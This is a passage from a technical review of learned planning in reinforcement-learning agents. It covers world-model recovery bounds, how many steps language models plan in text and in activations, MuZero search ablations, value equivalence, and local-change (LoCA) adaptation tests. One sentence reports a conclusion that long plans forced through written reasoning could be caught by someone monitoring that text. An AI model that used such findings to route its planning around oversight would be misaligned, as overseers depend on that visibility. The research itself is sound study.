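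The bound remains informative even for poor agents. If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, but does so for goals of up to 1,000 subgoals, its choices still determine a probability of 0.7 to within about 0.065. For rare events, the error can exceed the probability itself. With 100 subgoals and a success rate 10% below the best possible, the error for an event with a probability of 0.01 can be as large as 0.015, so the agent may know nothing about it.

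Richens and colleagues also tried the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and improved as the agent learned to handle longer goals. Cifuentes later showed that a much smaller set of goals is enough, though for agents that act partly at random, the result requires a shortfall below one half.

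None of this shows that an agent plans with its model. The recovered model also describes the real environment, and it may differ from whatever the agent uses internally.

The theorem also does not cover Sokoban. Its proof requires that the agent can always go back and try again, but a box pushed into a corner can never be moved out, so many positions in a level cannot be reached from others. This gap matters because irreversible mistakes are one of the best reasons for an agent to plan.

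### Language models that reason in text

Developers train some language models to reason by rewarding them for correct final answers. Each piece of text the model writes is an action, and the update after a correct answer makes the whole chain of actions more likely. This training is as model-free as the DRC's, because the update doesn't involve predicting the consequences of actions. But the model can read what it has already written and use it as memory. In the two-room maze, a model could plan in its text by writing that left leads to 4 and right leads to 2, comparing the two, and going left.

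Bush and colleagues see a parallel between their DRC, which revises its plans, and DeepSeek-R1, a language model that was trained mainly by reinforcement learning and corrects itself in its written reasoning. The evidence of self-correction in DeepSeek-R1 is anecdotal until someone measures what the text contains.

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) used GPT-5 to turn each model's written reasoning about a two-player board game into a search tree. For example, if a model wrote that a corner move would let the opponent block, and then mentioned the centre without following it up, the tree would have a branch two moves deep for the corner and a branch one move deep for the centre. The extracted trees closely matched trees that people drew from the same texts. The models' planning was myopic, or short-sighted.

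Such a tree records the alternatives a model wrote about, which may not be the ones that decided its move. Probes have the same problem, and in both cases the remedy is to intervene, here by changing a branch in the text and checking whether the answer changes.

A model may also plan in its activations, where nobody can read the plan directly. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, 2026) measured how many steps models can plan this way, using path-finding puzzles that they had to answer in a single forward pass, without writing out intermediate steps. Training gave feedback only on the final answer. Small transformers trained from scratch discovered strategies of up to three steps, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five, and GPT-5.4 reached seven after seeing a few examples. Models could carry out a learned strategy for up to eight steps, so discovering a strategy seems to be harder than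 extending it. Newer models may well plan more steps, but the gain from very large increases in size was small.

Probes of models that do write out their reasoning give similar results. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that the activations mostly support the next step of the reasoning and contain little of the overall route, except perhaps a coarse gist on simple tasks. Like the Sokoban work, *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information about later text that a probe can read from information that the model demonstrably uses. In all three model families tested, the information a probe could read became stronger as models grew, but its strength and location varied a lot between families.

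Xu concludes from the short horizon that if long plans have to pass through the written text, a person or program monitoring the text has a chance of catching them.

It is much harder to say how much of this planning comes from reinforcement learning. The DRC started from random weights and had no examples of planning to copy, whereas a language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text by people who were planning. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) concludes that thinking emerges only if the initial policy contains useful sub-policies that "thinking" actions can trigger, and its experiments suggest that step-by-step reasoning in language models works this way. On this account, reinforcement learning teaches the model when to use an ability it already has.

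*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) is a theoretical analysis of models that learn to find routes between points. Imitating correct examples can teach a model which points tend to appear together, while reinforcement learning does better mainly because the model explores. However, basic policy-gradient training causes the model's answers to lose diversity. A model that always produces the same route may have a good policy, but it does little to compare alternatives.

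### Conditions that seem to favour learned planning

Every network here with signs of internal planning does a lot of sequential computation before it acts. The DRCs apply nine layers per move, Leela has 15 layers and the ResNet has 24 blocks. Recurrence does not appear to be necessary, since the ResNet and Leela have none, but it lets a network continue a plan from one move to the next, as DRC(9,1) does when its single tick per move is not enough. Written reasoning similarly lets a language model get around the limit that Xu measured.

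Training on varied situations is plausibly a condition for learned planning, since it prevents a network from memorizing its answers. The Sokoban agents trained on 900,000 levels, the Mini PacMan agent on random mazes, and Leela on a huge range of chess positions. Because all of them had variety, these studies cannot show whether it made a difference. Testing this would require comparing them with the same networks trained on a handful of fixed levels or positions.

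The idea that irreversible errors encourage networks to learn planning rests on a similarly small sample. The evidence of planning is strongest in Sokoban and chess, where a player cannot undo a bad move, and weakest in Mini PacMan, where the player can retrace most of its steps unless a ghost catches it. The games differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle much. Sandmann and colleagues' results also suggest that networks can learn caution as well as foresight from serious mistakes, and that caution prevailed in the puzzles they studied.

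The known examples of learned planning may also reflect where researchers know how to look for it. Sokoban networks and Leela both keep separate activations for each square of the board, so researchers had a good chance of guessing where the plan would be. Bush and colleagues expect their square-by-square method to fail for agents without this layout, such as the fully connected networks that control simulated robots. If a probe found no plan in one of those networks, the network could still have one.

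## How much MuZero's search contributes

MuZero searches before every move, so it is an optimizer at run time on almost any definition. But its strength may not come from searching at run time, because it also searches during training and its network learns from the results. Hamrick and colleagues separated the effects of these uses of search by turning it off in some parts of training and play and leaving it on in others.

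### Five versions of MuZero

Search does three jobs in MuZero. It produces the visit counts that the policy prior learns to imitate, it chooses the moves in the games that supply the training data, and it chooses the moves after training. Hamrick and colleagues compared full MuZero with four reduced versions:

| Version | Tree search sets the training targets | Tree search picks moves in training | Tree search picks moves in the final test | Median score |
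|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | No | No | No | 46.7 |
| Learn | Yes | No | No | 68.5 |
| Data | No | Yes | No | 66.7 |
| Learn+Data | Yes | Yes | No | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 |

Scores are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100. A version that doesn't use search to compute its targets looks only one step ahead, and a version that doesn't use search to choose its moves samples them from the policy prior. The One-Step version also learns to predict only one step ahead instead of five, which makes it nearly model-free.

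The eight tasks were two Atari games (Hero and Ms. Pacman), the simplified Minipacman, Sokoban, Go on a 9-by-9 board, and three simulated control tasks. In the control tasks, a two-part pendulum (Acrobot) has to swing up and balance, a cheetah has to run and a humanoid has to stand. The median hides large differences between them:

| Task | Learn | Data | Learn+Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
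| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| 9x9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |

The last column shows how much of its strength MuZero keeps when it trains with search but plays without it. It keeps about 88% or more in six of the eight tasks, including Hero, where it loses nothing. The exceptions are Acrobot and Go. Without search, the Go agent won 40% of its games against Pachi, a program that plays like a strong amateur, compared with 72% with search.

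Search matters more in Sokoban than the score of 88.1 suggests. The full agent solved 97% of levels and the agent without search solved 85%, so switching off search made failures five times as common.

Hamrick and colleagues conclude that search is most useful during training, and their results support this for most of the tasks. Of the two ways search helps training, producing better targets mattered more in Cheetah, Sokoban and Go, while producing better training games mattered more in the other five tasks. In Sokoban, an agent that used search to choose its moves but not to compute its targets solved no levels.

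### How much search is enough

Hamrick and colleagues tested how deep the training search has to be by limiting the depth of the tree, keeping the number of simulations fixed, and measuring how well the resulting policy prior played without search. Depth made little difference in most tasks. Deeper trees helped in Acrobot, Ms. Pacman, Sokoban and Go and hurt in Minipacman, but even in Sokoban and Go, trees only two steps deep gave reasonable results.

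The number of simulations had a stronger effect. More simulations generally produced a better prior, although too many made it worse in several tasks. In Ms. Pacman, two simulations per move were enough for the agent to learn well.

Extra search after training did little to improve performance. Hamrick and colleagues gave agents up to 625 simulations per move in every task except Go. Scores rose slightly in Acrobot and Sokoban and fell in Minipacman, and the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual search.

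An obvious explanation is that longer searches rely on more of the model's mistakes. But when the researchers replaced the learned model with the real simulator, which makes no mistakes, the median gain over the usual agent was only about 2 points. (Ms. Pacman's score more than doubled, partly because the simulator keeps track of when the ghosts will stop being edible, which the agent can't see.)

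The remaining source of error is the value function, which scores the positions where the search stops. Hamrick and colleagues showed this error by replacing Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Their version ignored the policy prior and chose the action with the highest value it found. Performance dropped sharply with any amount of this search, even when it used the real simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations can try each action once. An agent that did this and picked the action leading to the highest value played much worse than one that just followed the prior.

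The value function learns from games in which the agent mostly makes sensible moves, so its estimates are least reliable after moves the agent would rarely make. A search that tries every move and picks the one with the highest estimated value will favor the rare moves whose values are most overestimated.

Search also did little to help agents in unfamiliar mazes. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model improved scores slightly up to 125 simulations, but scores fell sharply with more. Searching with the real simulator helped more, but the agents still scored far below agents trained on that kind of maze.

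### What MuZero's model has to get right

A model can be useful for planning without being an accurate picture of the world. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise using the Bellman update, the calculation that combines one step of reward with the value of the next state:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big]$$

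Here the policy $\pi$ chooses the action $a$, the environment supplies the next state $s'$, and $v$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. A model has its own version of this update, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$, which uses predicted rewards and states. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions, if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v$$

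for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose that going left in the two-room maze leads to a room worth 5 half the time and to a room worth 3 otherwise, but a model predicts that it always leads to a third room worth 4. The true dynamics and the model both give going left a value of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the model's error doesn't hurt a planner that uses these values.

The model fails if the set of functions grows to include one that assigns 1 to the third room and 0 to every other state, because that function gives 0 in the real maze and 0.9 in the model. Each new policy or function can rule out more models. With 100 states and four actions, a model of the transitions has 39,600 free numbers. With four suitable policies, each additional independent function lowers the upper limit on how many stay free by 400, and after 100 functions only the true model is left.

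That would defeat the purpose, which was to let the model ignore irrelevant details. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires only that the model give every policy the same value as the environment does. If a lamp in the left room flickers without affecting any reward, no policy's value depends on it, so a model in which the lamp is always off still qualifies.

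"Proper Value Equivalence" (Grimm et al., 2021) proves that if a model gives every deterministic policy the same value as the real environment does, planning perfectly in that model produces a policy that is optimal in the real environment. The values must match for every deterministic policy because any policy the model gets wrong could be the best one.

MuZero's training has a similar aim, so its hidden states need not resemble the board or the screen. Under mild assumptions, its loss is an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence, so reducing the loss to zero would make the model properly value equivalent.

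MuZero can't attain the guarantee in practice because it trains only on the policies it has followed. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, that minimizing the loss as researchers normally use it doesn't always recover the correct model and value function.

### Where the model is accurate

He and colleagues measured how close MuZero comes to value equivalence. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the discounted rewards that the actions really earned, $r$, with the rewards that the model predicted, $u$:

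$$\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k u_t^k\Big|$$

To evaluate a policy, they averaged the difference over the sequences it would produce.

The first test used MuZero's own behaviour policy, which generates its training data. The errors were close to zero for short sequences and grew steadily with sequence length, even though no sequence was longer than the five or ten steps the model had trained on. He and colleagues conclude that the model isn't fully value equivalent even for the policy on which it should be most accurate.

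They then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely MuZero was to choose them. The error was larger for less likely sequences.

A third test measured how well a model from one point in training could evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models gave very inaccurate values for the better policies that came later. This limits the improvements planning can find, because search can't identify a much better policy if the model gives it the wrong value.

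He and colleagues also tested planning itself. They replaced the value function at the end of each simulated line with random play inside the model, so that any benefit would have to come from the model. They ran the search with MuZero's policy prior and with a uniform prior, which treats all actions alike. Search with the uniform prior worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Search with MuZero's prior, given enough simulations, beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout.

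The prior thus does more than save time. It also keeps the search among actions that the model can evaluate. An invented example shows how. A position has three moves:

| Move | Prior probability | Value according to the model | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 38% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 2% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The model is wrong about C because MuZero has hardly ever played it. A search with a uniform prior tries C almost immediately, gets a predicted value of 0.9 and spends most of its simulations there. Under MuZero's selection rule, an untried move with a 2% prior scores only about 0.18 after 50 simulations, so the search tries only A and B, and visits B slightly more often. It therefore improves on the prior, which favoured A, without using the model's wrong prediction for C.

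The protection wears off as the search gets longer. After about 600 simulations, C's neglect bonus is large enough for the search to try it. C gets every simulation after that and becomes the most visited move after roughly 1,100, so the longer search picks a worse move with the same model.

### Why search still beats the prior

He and colleagues also found that MuZero with search clearly outperformed its own prior throughout training in all three games, which seems hard to reconcile with these errors.

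The example partly explains why the search improves on the prior. The search only has to tell good moves from slightly better ones among those the agent already considers, where the model is fairly accurate. The prior also always lags behind the search, because it is learning to copy a search that keeps improving as the networks improve. Schrittwieser and colleagues found the same persistent gap in Ms. Pacman.

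MuZero's full search also uses the value function to score the final states of the action sequences it explores, and He and colleagues point out that some of the improvement may come from these scores. Results in Breakout support this, since the full search beat the prior there but the search that relied on the model without the value function did not.

Guei, Ju and colleagues suggest another reason in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024). They trained MuZero on 9x9 Go, the board game Gomoku and three Atari games, along with a decoder that turned its hidden states back into images. The decoder had little overall effect on how well MuZero played. The images got blurrier the further ahead the model predicted, especially in the Atari games. One Gomoku search tree contained impossible positions, including one in which White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The predicted values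 still favoured Black, and in general they stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game.

Guei and colleagues then measured the error in the average of many predicted values, because Monte Carlo tree search scores a move by averaging. In Go, averages over 15 or 30 steps were much more accurate than single predictions, apparently because overestimates and underestimates cancelled. For example, if the true value is 0.5, estimates of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4 are all wrong, but their average is correct. Hamrick and colleagues' version of breadth-first search took the maximum instead, which would be 0.7.

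Averaging can't cancel errors that are all in the same direction. When Guei and colleagues increased the number of simulations, the Go and Gomoku agents kept getting stronger, while the Breakout and Ms. Pacman agents got worse after some thousands of simulations. The extra simulations made no difference in Pong, though the errors there stayed within limits.

### Does the model mainly enrich the network?

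Because the model supports only limited improvement by planning, He and colleagues speculate that its main benefit may be to give MuZero a more powerful representation of values and policies, as in networks that have a planning-like structure but are trained model-free. Learning to predict rewards and values several steps ahead would then improve the network even without search.

Hamrick and colleagues' Sokoban agent offers some support. Its dynamics function was a DRC with three layers and one tick, from the same family as the model-free Sokoban networks. MuZero computes its prior for the current position without the dynamics function, so switching off search also switched off the DRC. Some of the 12 percentage points the agent lost may therefore come from losing extra layers of computation rather than from losing a comparison between moves.

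One-Step uses search differently from the other versions and also learns to predict only one step, so a richer representation in the other versions could explain some of its low score. But the Data and Learn+Data versions both learn to predict five steps, and their median scores are 66.7 and 90.3, respectively. The representation can't account for that gap, because the two versions' training differs only in whether a full tree search supplies the targets.

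The best evidence that search helps MuZero during play comes from Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it on full-sized Go with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move, then let it search for up to 10 seconds. It kept getting stronger with more time and matched AlphaZero, which searches with the real rules. In Atari, by contrast, the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulations. The gap between the network alone and the network with search was also much larger in Go than in Ms. Pacman, and in Go it persisted throughout training.

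MuZero's search is close to being only a training aid in Hero, but in Go it clearly contributes at run time too. How much run-time search contributes depends on both the agent and the task. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, whether an agent is an optimizer depends only on whether it searches, so MuZero meets the definition equally well in both games. The ablations also do not show that an agent without its search has stopped optimizing, since the prior might have learned some search of its own.

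### Search in newer agents

More recent work on this question has mostly used simulated robots. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) compares two similar agents. TD-MPC2 plans three steps ahead with a learned model before every action. MR.Q also learns to predict next states and rewards, but only to obtain better representations, and it acts without search, so it is almost exactly the agent that the deflationary reading describes.

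Removing the planner from TD-MPC2 made it worse on nearly all tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite. Adding the same planner to MR.Q made it worse on all of them, although its model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's. The cause was similar to that of the breadth-first collapse. The planner chose actions that the policy network would not have chosen, and the value function overestimated their results because its training assumes that the policy network picks the next action.

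Chang and colleagues corrected this by training ten value functions and always using the lowest estimate. With a few smaller changes, this produced a new agent called MRS.Q:

| Benchmark | MR.Q, no search | MR.Q with search | MRS.Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench, without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

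The corrected search adds little or nothing on the first two benchmarks and nearly doubles the score on the last, where the robot has the most joints to control. These agents searched both while collecting data and in the final test, so the comparison doesn't show which use of search mattered.

Chang and colleagues also describe a simple case in which search fails with a perfect model and a perfect value function. The agent has ten actions at each step, only one of which keeps it on the path to the reward. A planner that tries 1,000 random sequences has a 63% chance of finding a good one when it looks three steps ahead, but only about one chance in ten million when it looks ten steps ahead. Acting directly on the value function would solve the task without search.

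Two other studies compared a planner with its own policy network when choosing actions. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports a performance gap between TD-MPC2's policy network and its planner. *MODIP* (2026), which uses a planner's actions to improve a policy, found that planning while acting helped substantially in a simulated running task and two kitchen tasks, where the policy alone was not good enough. A gap is less surprising in TD-MPC2 than in MuZero because TD-MPC2 trains its policy network to choose actions with high estimated values, whereas MuZero trains its prior to copy the search directly.

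## How deep agents respond to a local change in reward

All the comparisons of agents with and without search used the same rewards in training and testing. Planning should help most when something changes, because a planner that learns one new fact can use it in all its decisions. Van Seijen and colleagues designed their local-change test (LoCA) to measure how well an agent uses new information this way, and well-known model-based agents did surprisingly badly on it.

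### The test

LoCA is a larger version of the reward change in the two-room maze. Episodes can end in two places, T1 and T2, on opposite sides of the environment. In task A, reaching T1 gives a reward of 4 and reaching T2 gives 2. In task B, T1 gives 1 and T2 still gives 2. Nothing else gives a reward, and actions have the same effects in both tasks.

A one-way passage leads into a small area around T1. An agent that starts inside can't get out, so it learns only about T1.

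The discount has to be close to 1, so that the size of a reward matters more than its distance. Van Seijen and colleagues used 0.97 in their first experiments, which halves a reward's value for about every 23 steps of distance. In task A the agent should therefore head for T1 unless T1 is at least 23 steps further away than T2. In task B the same rule favours T2. Changing the reward in one corner therefore reverses the best direction almost everywhere.

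The experiment has three phases:

1. The agent trains on task A, starting from anywhere, until its policy, values and model stop changing.
2. The task switches to B, but the agent always starts inside the area around T1. It can learn that T1 now gives 1, and it sees nothing else.
3. The agent trains on task B, starting from anywhere.

During the third phase, the researchers pause training at regular intervals and start the agent roughly halfway between T1 and T2. They record the fraction of runs, $f_i$, in which it reaches T2 within a time limit. The LoCA regret is

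$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} (1 - f_i)\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between measurements. If they measure every 1,000 steps and find 0%, then 40%, then 100% from there on, the regret is 1,000 + 600 = 1,600 steps. An ideal planner scores 0, because it has already worked out in the second phase that it should go to T2.

### Planners and learners on a small grid

Van Seijen and colleagues first tried the test on a grid of 25 by 4 squares, with agents that stored a separate entry for every state. One model-free agent used Q-learning, the temporal-difference update from the two-room maze. Another used Sarsa, a similar method that learns from the action the agent really takes next, in a version that passes each correction back along the recent path. For comparison, the researchers also trained each agent on task B from scratch. The table gives regret in thousands of steps:

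| Agent | Task B from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Full planning at every step | 7.29 | 0 |
| Full planning, model learns ten times more slowly | 78.79 | 0 |
| Full planning, five times as many states to learn | 32.98 | 0 |
| Model, but only one value update per step | 10.25 | 1.72 |
| Sarsa | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Q-learning | 68.25 | 39.52 |

The first column shows why learning speed on a single task is a poor measure of planning. Sarsa learned slightly faster than the planner that had to handle irrelevant extra states, and much faster than the planner that learned its model slowly. LoCA regret clearly separates Sarsa from the full planners, which all scored 0 however slowly they had learned their models.

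Having a model was not enough, though. Van Seijen and colleagues also tested agents whose models predicted several steps ahead at once:

| Model | Task B from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 42.98 | 1.68 |
| Two steps | 40.25 | 24.87 |
| Five steps | 34.51 | 34.77 |

Longer predictions helped the agent learn a single task but made it much worse at adapting when the reward changed. A one-step model predicts the next state from the current state and action, so its prediction doesn't depend on the agent's policy. A two-step model takes the same inputs but predicts the state two steps later, which also depends on the second action. The agent's policy chooses that action, so the model learns predictions that hold only for the old policy.

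In a corridor of seven squares, with T1 at the left end and T2 at the right, an agent learns during task A to walk left. When it stands on square 4, in the middle, its two-step model predicts that stepping right will lead back to square 4, because in training the agent always turned back after such a step. For the same reason, the model predicts that stepping right from square 5 will lead back to square 5. The model connects an action with the reward of 2 only on square 6, next to T2, and it never predicts reaching square 6 from another square. The agent therefore can't find the way to T2, however long it plans.

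The successor representation adapted to the reward change in the two-room maze without planning, but it has the same weakness here because its stored predictions come from a policy that almost always ends at T1. LoCA is therefore harder to pass without planning than a simple reward revaluation. An agent could still pass it without planning if it had stored predictions for several policies, including one that walks to T2.

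### MuZero on Mountain Car

Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, a standard task in which a cart with a weak engine has to climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill. T2 was the bottom, and the cart had to be almost at rest there to reach it. The area near the top served as the one-way passage, because every action there pushed the cart towards T1.

MuZero's best LoCA regret was 2.24, against 7.30 for Sarsa. In that setting, it learned task B from scratch more slowly than Sarsa (15.21 against 12.55), so it had gained a lot from the first two phases. But its regret did not reach 0, even though the task has only two state variables, position and velocity. Doubling the number of simulations per move to 100 made little difference. PlaNet never learned to solve the task, probably because reaching either end takes 80 to 120 steps.

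They suspected that MuZero's training ties it to its old policy, as in the multi-step models. Wan and colleagues later described one way this could happen. MuZero trains its value function on estimates stored during earlier searches. During the second phase, the estimates for states outside the T1 area still date from when T1 gave 4. With 50 simulations, the search tree can't be more than 50 steps deep, so from the middle of Mountain Car the search has to rely on an outdated value function.

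### From a score to a yes-or-no answer

Wan and colleagues argued that a regret of 2.24 is less informative than it seems. Regret depends on where the evaluation runs start and how much time the agent has to reach T2. If actions have random effects, even an ideal planner sometimes ends up at T1, so its regret might not be 0.

Their main objection concerns the third phase. By then the agent can visit the whole environment, and nearly every reinforcement learning method relearns from direct experience. A good representation or better exploration also speeds up this relearning. A score above 0 therefore combines the effects of planning with those of other factors, and part of MuZero's advantage over Sarsa may not come from planning.

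Wan and colleagues therefore measured the average return from all starting states in each phase and checked only whether the agent became nearly optimal. An agent counts as adaptive if it does so in both the first and second phases, and as non-adaptive if it does so only in the first. If it fails in the first phase, the test is inconclusive. The third phase is still useful for checking that the agent can learn task B at all.

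One experiment compared three planners that stored a separate entry for every state. The first two used the same one-step model and made one value update per step, but the first updated a randomly chosen state while the second updated the state it was in. The third updated random states using a two-step model. All three learned task A about equally well, but only the first adapted to the change in reward.

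The planner that updated its current state failed because it visited only the T1 area during the second phase, so its values elsewhere did not change. The two agents that failed collected less reward than Sarsa, which still walked to T1 and got a reward of 1, while they mostly moved back and forth and got nothing. This makes sense for the planner with the one-step model, because the old values still rise towards T1 but the corrected values inside the area are low, so the agent would walk up to the edge and turn back.

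### PlaNet and DreamerV2

For agents that learn from images, Wan and colleagues modified Reacher, a task in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target with its tip. They put two targets in opposite corners and a one-way passage around one of them. They also enlarged PlaNet's search to 4,000 action sequences of 50 steps, refined over 25 rounds, so that it solved task A reliably.

Neither PlaNet nor DreamerV2, the second version of Dreamer, adapted. Both train their models on recorded experience from a replay buffer. When the agents kept the old recordings, DreamerV2 continued to overestimate the reward at T1, and both agents did badly even in the third phase. When the buffer was emptied at each change of phase, the model learned the new reward at T1 but no longer predicted the correct rewards elsewhere.

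Wan and colleagues identified four ways in which a model-based agent can fail:

- It updates values only for the state it is in.
- Its model's predictions depend on the policy it followed in training.
- It keeps a large replay buffer, and old data interfere with new data.
- It keeps a small replay buffer, and its neural network forgets what it no longer sees.

The last two form a dilemma, and the interference can be strong. If a share $p$ of the rewards a network has seen at T1 are old, and it learns the average of old and new rewards, it will predict $4p + (1 - p) = 1 + 3p$. With equal numbers of old and new recordings, the prediction is 2.5, which is still higher than the 2 at T2. The planner switches to T2 only once fewer than a third of the recordings are old.

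Wan and colleagues avoided the dilemma by using linear Dyna instead of neural networks. In linear Dyna, each state activates a few features, and the model and values are weighted sums of those features. Distant states share few features, so learning about one hardly affects the others. The original algorithm failed because it planned from artificial inputs with one active feature each, which matched no real state. The modified algorithm planned from a buffer of states the agent had visited, and it came close to optimal in the second phase, even when half the actions were random. This buffer doesn't go out of date when a reward changes, because it holds only the states to plan from and the model predicts the outcomes. A neural-network version of the modified algorithm, with recorded outcomes in its buffer, failed at every setting they tried.

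### Forgetting only what is nearby

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) presents a replay buffer that lets neural networks adapt to such a change. An ordinary buffer that is full deletes its oldest recording, whereas this buffer deletes the oldest recording from the new recording's neighbourhood. New visits to T1 therefore replace old visits to T1, and the recordings of T2 stay.

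The agent needs a way to identify neighbouring states. At the start of training it acts at random, and a separate network learns to place states close together if they are one action apart. That network then stays fixed.

With this buffer, a neural-network version of Dyna-Q adapted in both Mountain Car and a small grid world seen as an image, where it had failed with ordinary buffers of every size. The buffer stored about 30,000 recordings in Mountain Car, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer, and 25,600 in the grid world (100 for each of the 256 states), compared with 1.8 million.

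PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted too. At the end of the second phase, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 at T1. With a large ordinary buffer, it predicted about 2.5, as expected from an even mix of old and new recordings. With a small ordinary buffer, it predicted the reward at T1 correctly but no longer did so at T2.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues point out some limits of their experiments. Exploration was easy in all the tasks, so random behaviour was enough to learn which states were neighbours. Only rewards changed, and if transitions also changed, the neighbourhoods would have to change too. In Reacher the targets were about 25 actions away, and the researchers expect longer tasks to need better planning as well as a better model.

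### Later tests

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave different parts of the environment their own reward predictors. When an unexpected reward arrived, the agent deleted its old stored experience from that part and retrained only that part's predictor. Ordinary versions of Dyna-Q, PlaNet and Dreamer again failed to adapt. Agents with local forgetting again adapted, but agents with separate predictors did so much faster.

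They also made the test harder by adding noise to the rewards and, in one version, making the area around T1 slippery after the change. The ranking of the agents stayed similar. However, their method suits this test unusually well because it divides the environment by reward, and in every run it found exactly three parts, namely T1, T2 and everything else. An environment with smoothly varying rewards would have no such obvious divisions.

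Two 2026 papers study changes over longer periods. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that after the same change in an environment's dynamics, it can be better to delete old data if the change is permanent and to keep them if the old conditions return. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* adds a detector to DreamerV3 that discards outdated data when the dynamics shift, so that the model can learn the new dynamics.

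In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026), Dreamer-type agents learned several tasks in turn and never emptied their buffer. The world model and critic retained the old tasks, and only the actor got worse. Reinforcement learning in the frozen world model did not restore a lost skill in any of three runs, while training the actor to imitate itself restored it in all three. This doesn't contradict Wan and colleagues' diagnosis, because recordings of an earlier task remain accurate for that task, whereas old recordings of T1 are inaccurate after the change. But the result shows that an accurate model may not be enough if the agent depends on background planning to turn it into behaviour.

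### What the test measures

The local-forgetting experiments confirm that LoCA measures how an agent learns, not how it acts. PlaNet searches before every action and DreamerV2 never does, yet both failed with an ordinary replay buffer and passed with the local-forgetting one. The agents use the buffer only during training, so changing it can affect their behavior only through what they learn.

The failures of MuZero and PlaNet are therefore weak evidence about whether these agents optimize when they act, because both were searching with out-of-date information.

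### A test for a frozen Sokoban network

An equivalent test for a frozen DRC needs a change that is visible on the board and far from the player, but that reverses the player's next important choice. The network then has to propagate the consequences across the board in its activations, just as a LoCA agent must propagate them across the environment through training.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* uses corridor levels in which the obvious first push blocks the way to a box and target at the far end. These levels could be adapted to test how an agent responds to a local change in reward. Suppose the far box begins on its target, so nothing needs doing in the corridor and the obvious push is correct. The agent stands still for a few steps while the network settles on this plan. The researchers then move the far box one square towards the entrance, off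 its target, so the obvious push would now make the level unsolvable.

The agent gets a few more steps to compute, and the researchers record its first push. Three comparisons would make the result easier to interpret:

- In an unchanged copy of the level, the agent should still make the obvious push. This rules out a network that is merely cautious near corridors.
- In another copy, the researchers change something at the far end that doesn't matter, such as adding a wall in an unused corner. This rules out a network that drops its plan whenever the board changes.
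- In a third copy, the far box is off its target from the start. If the agent does better here than after a change, the old plan in its memory is getting in the way.

The agent should get at least as many thinking steps after the change as it needed in the original levels. Testing it in corridors of different lengths would show whether the time needed still grows with distance.

Every target in Sokoban gives the same reward, so this test moves a box instead of changing a target's reward. A closer copy of LoCA would need a network trained on levels where a target's colour showed its reward. If the colours varied from level to level, the network would have to read them from the image, and the researchers could then change a target's colour mid-level.

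The closest existing evidence comes from levels where Bush and colleagues added or removed walls after play had begun. The network replaced its route in all five examples where an added wall blocked it, but it switched to the new shortcut in only three of the five where a wall was removed.

The removed walls are more relevant to LoCA than the added ones, which make the old plan impossible. When a wall is removed, the old route still leads to a target but is worse than the alternative, just as T1 still gives a reward of 1 in task B.

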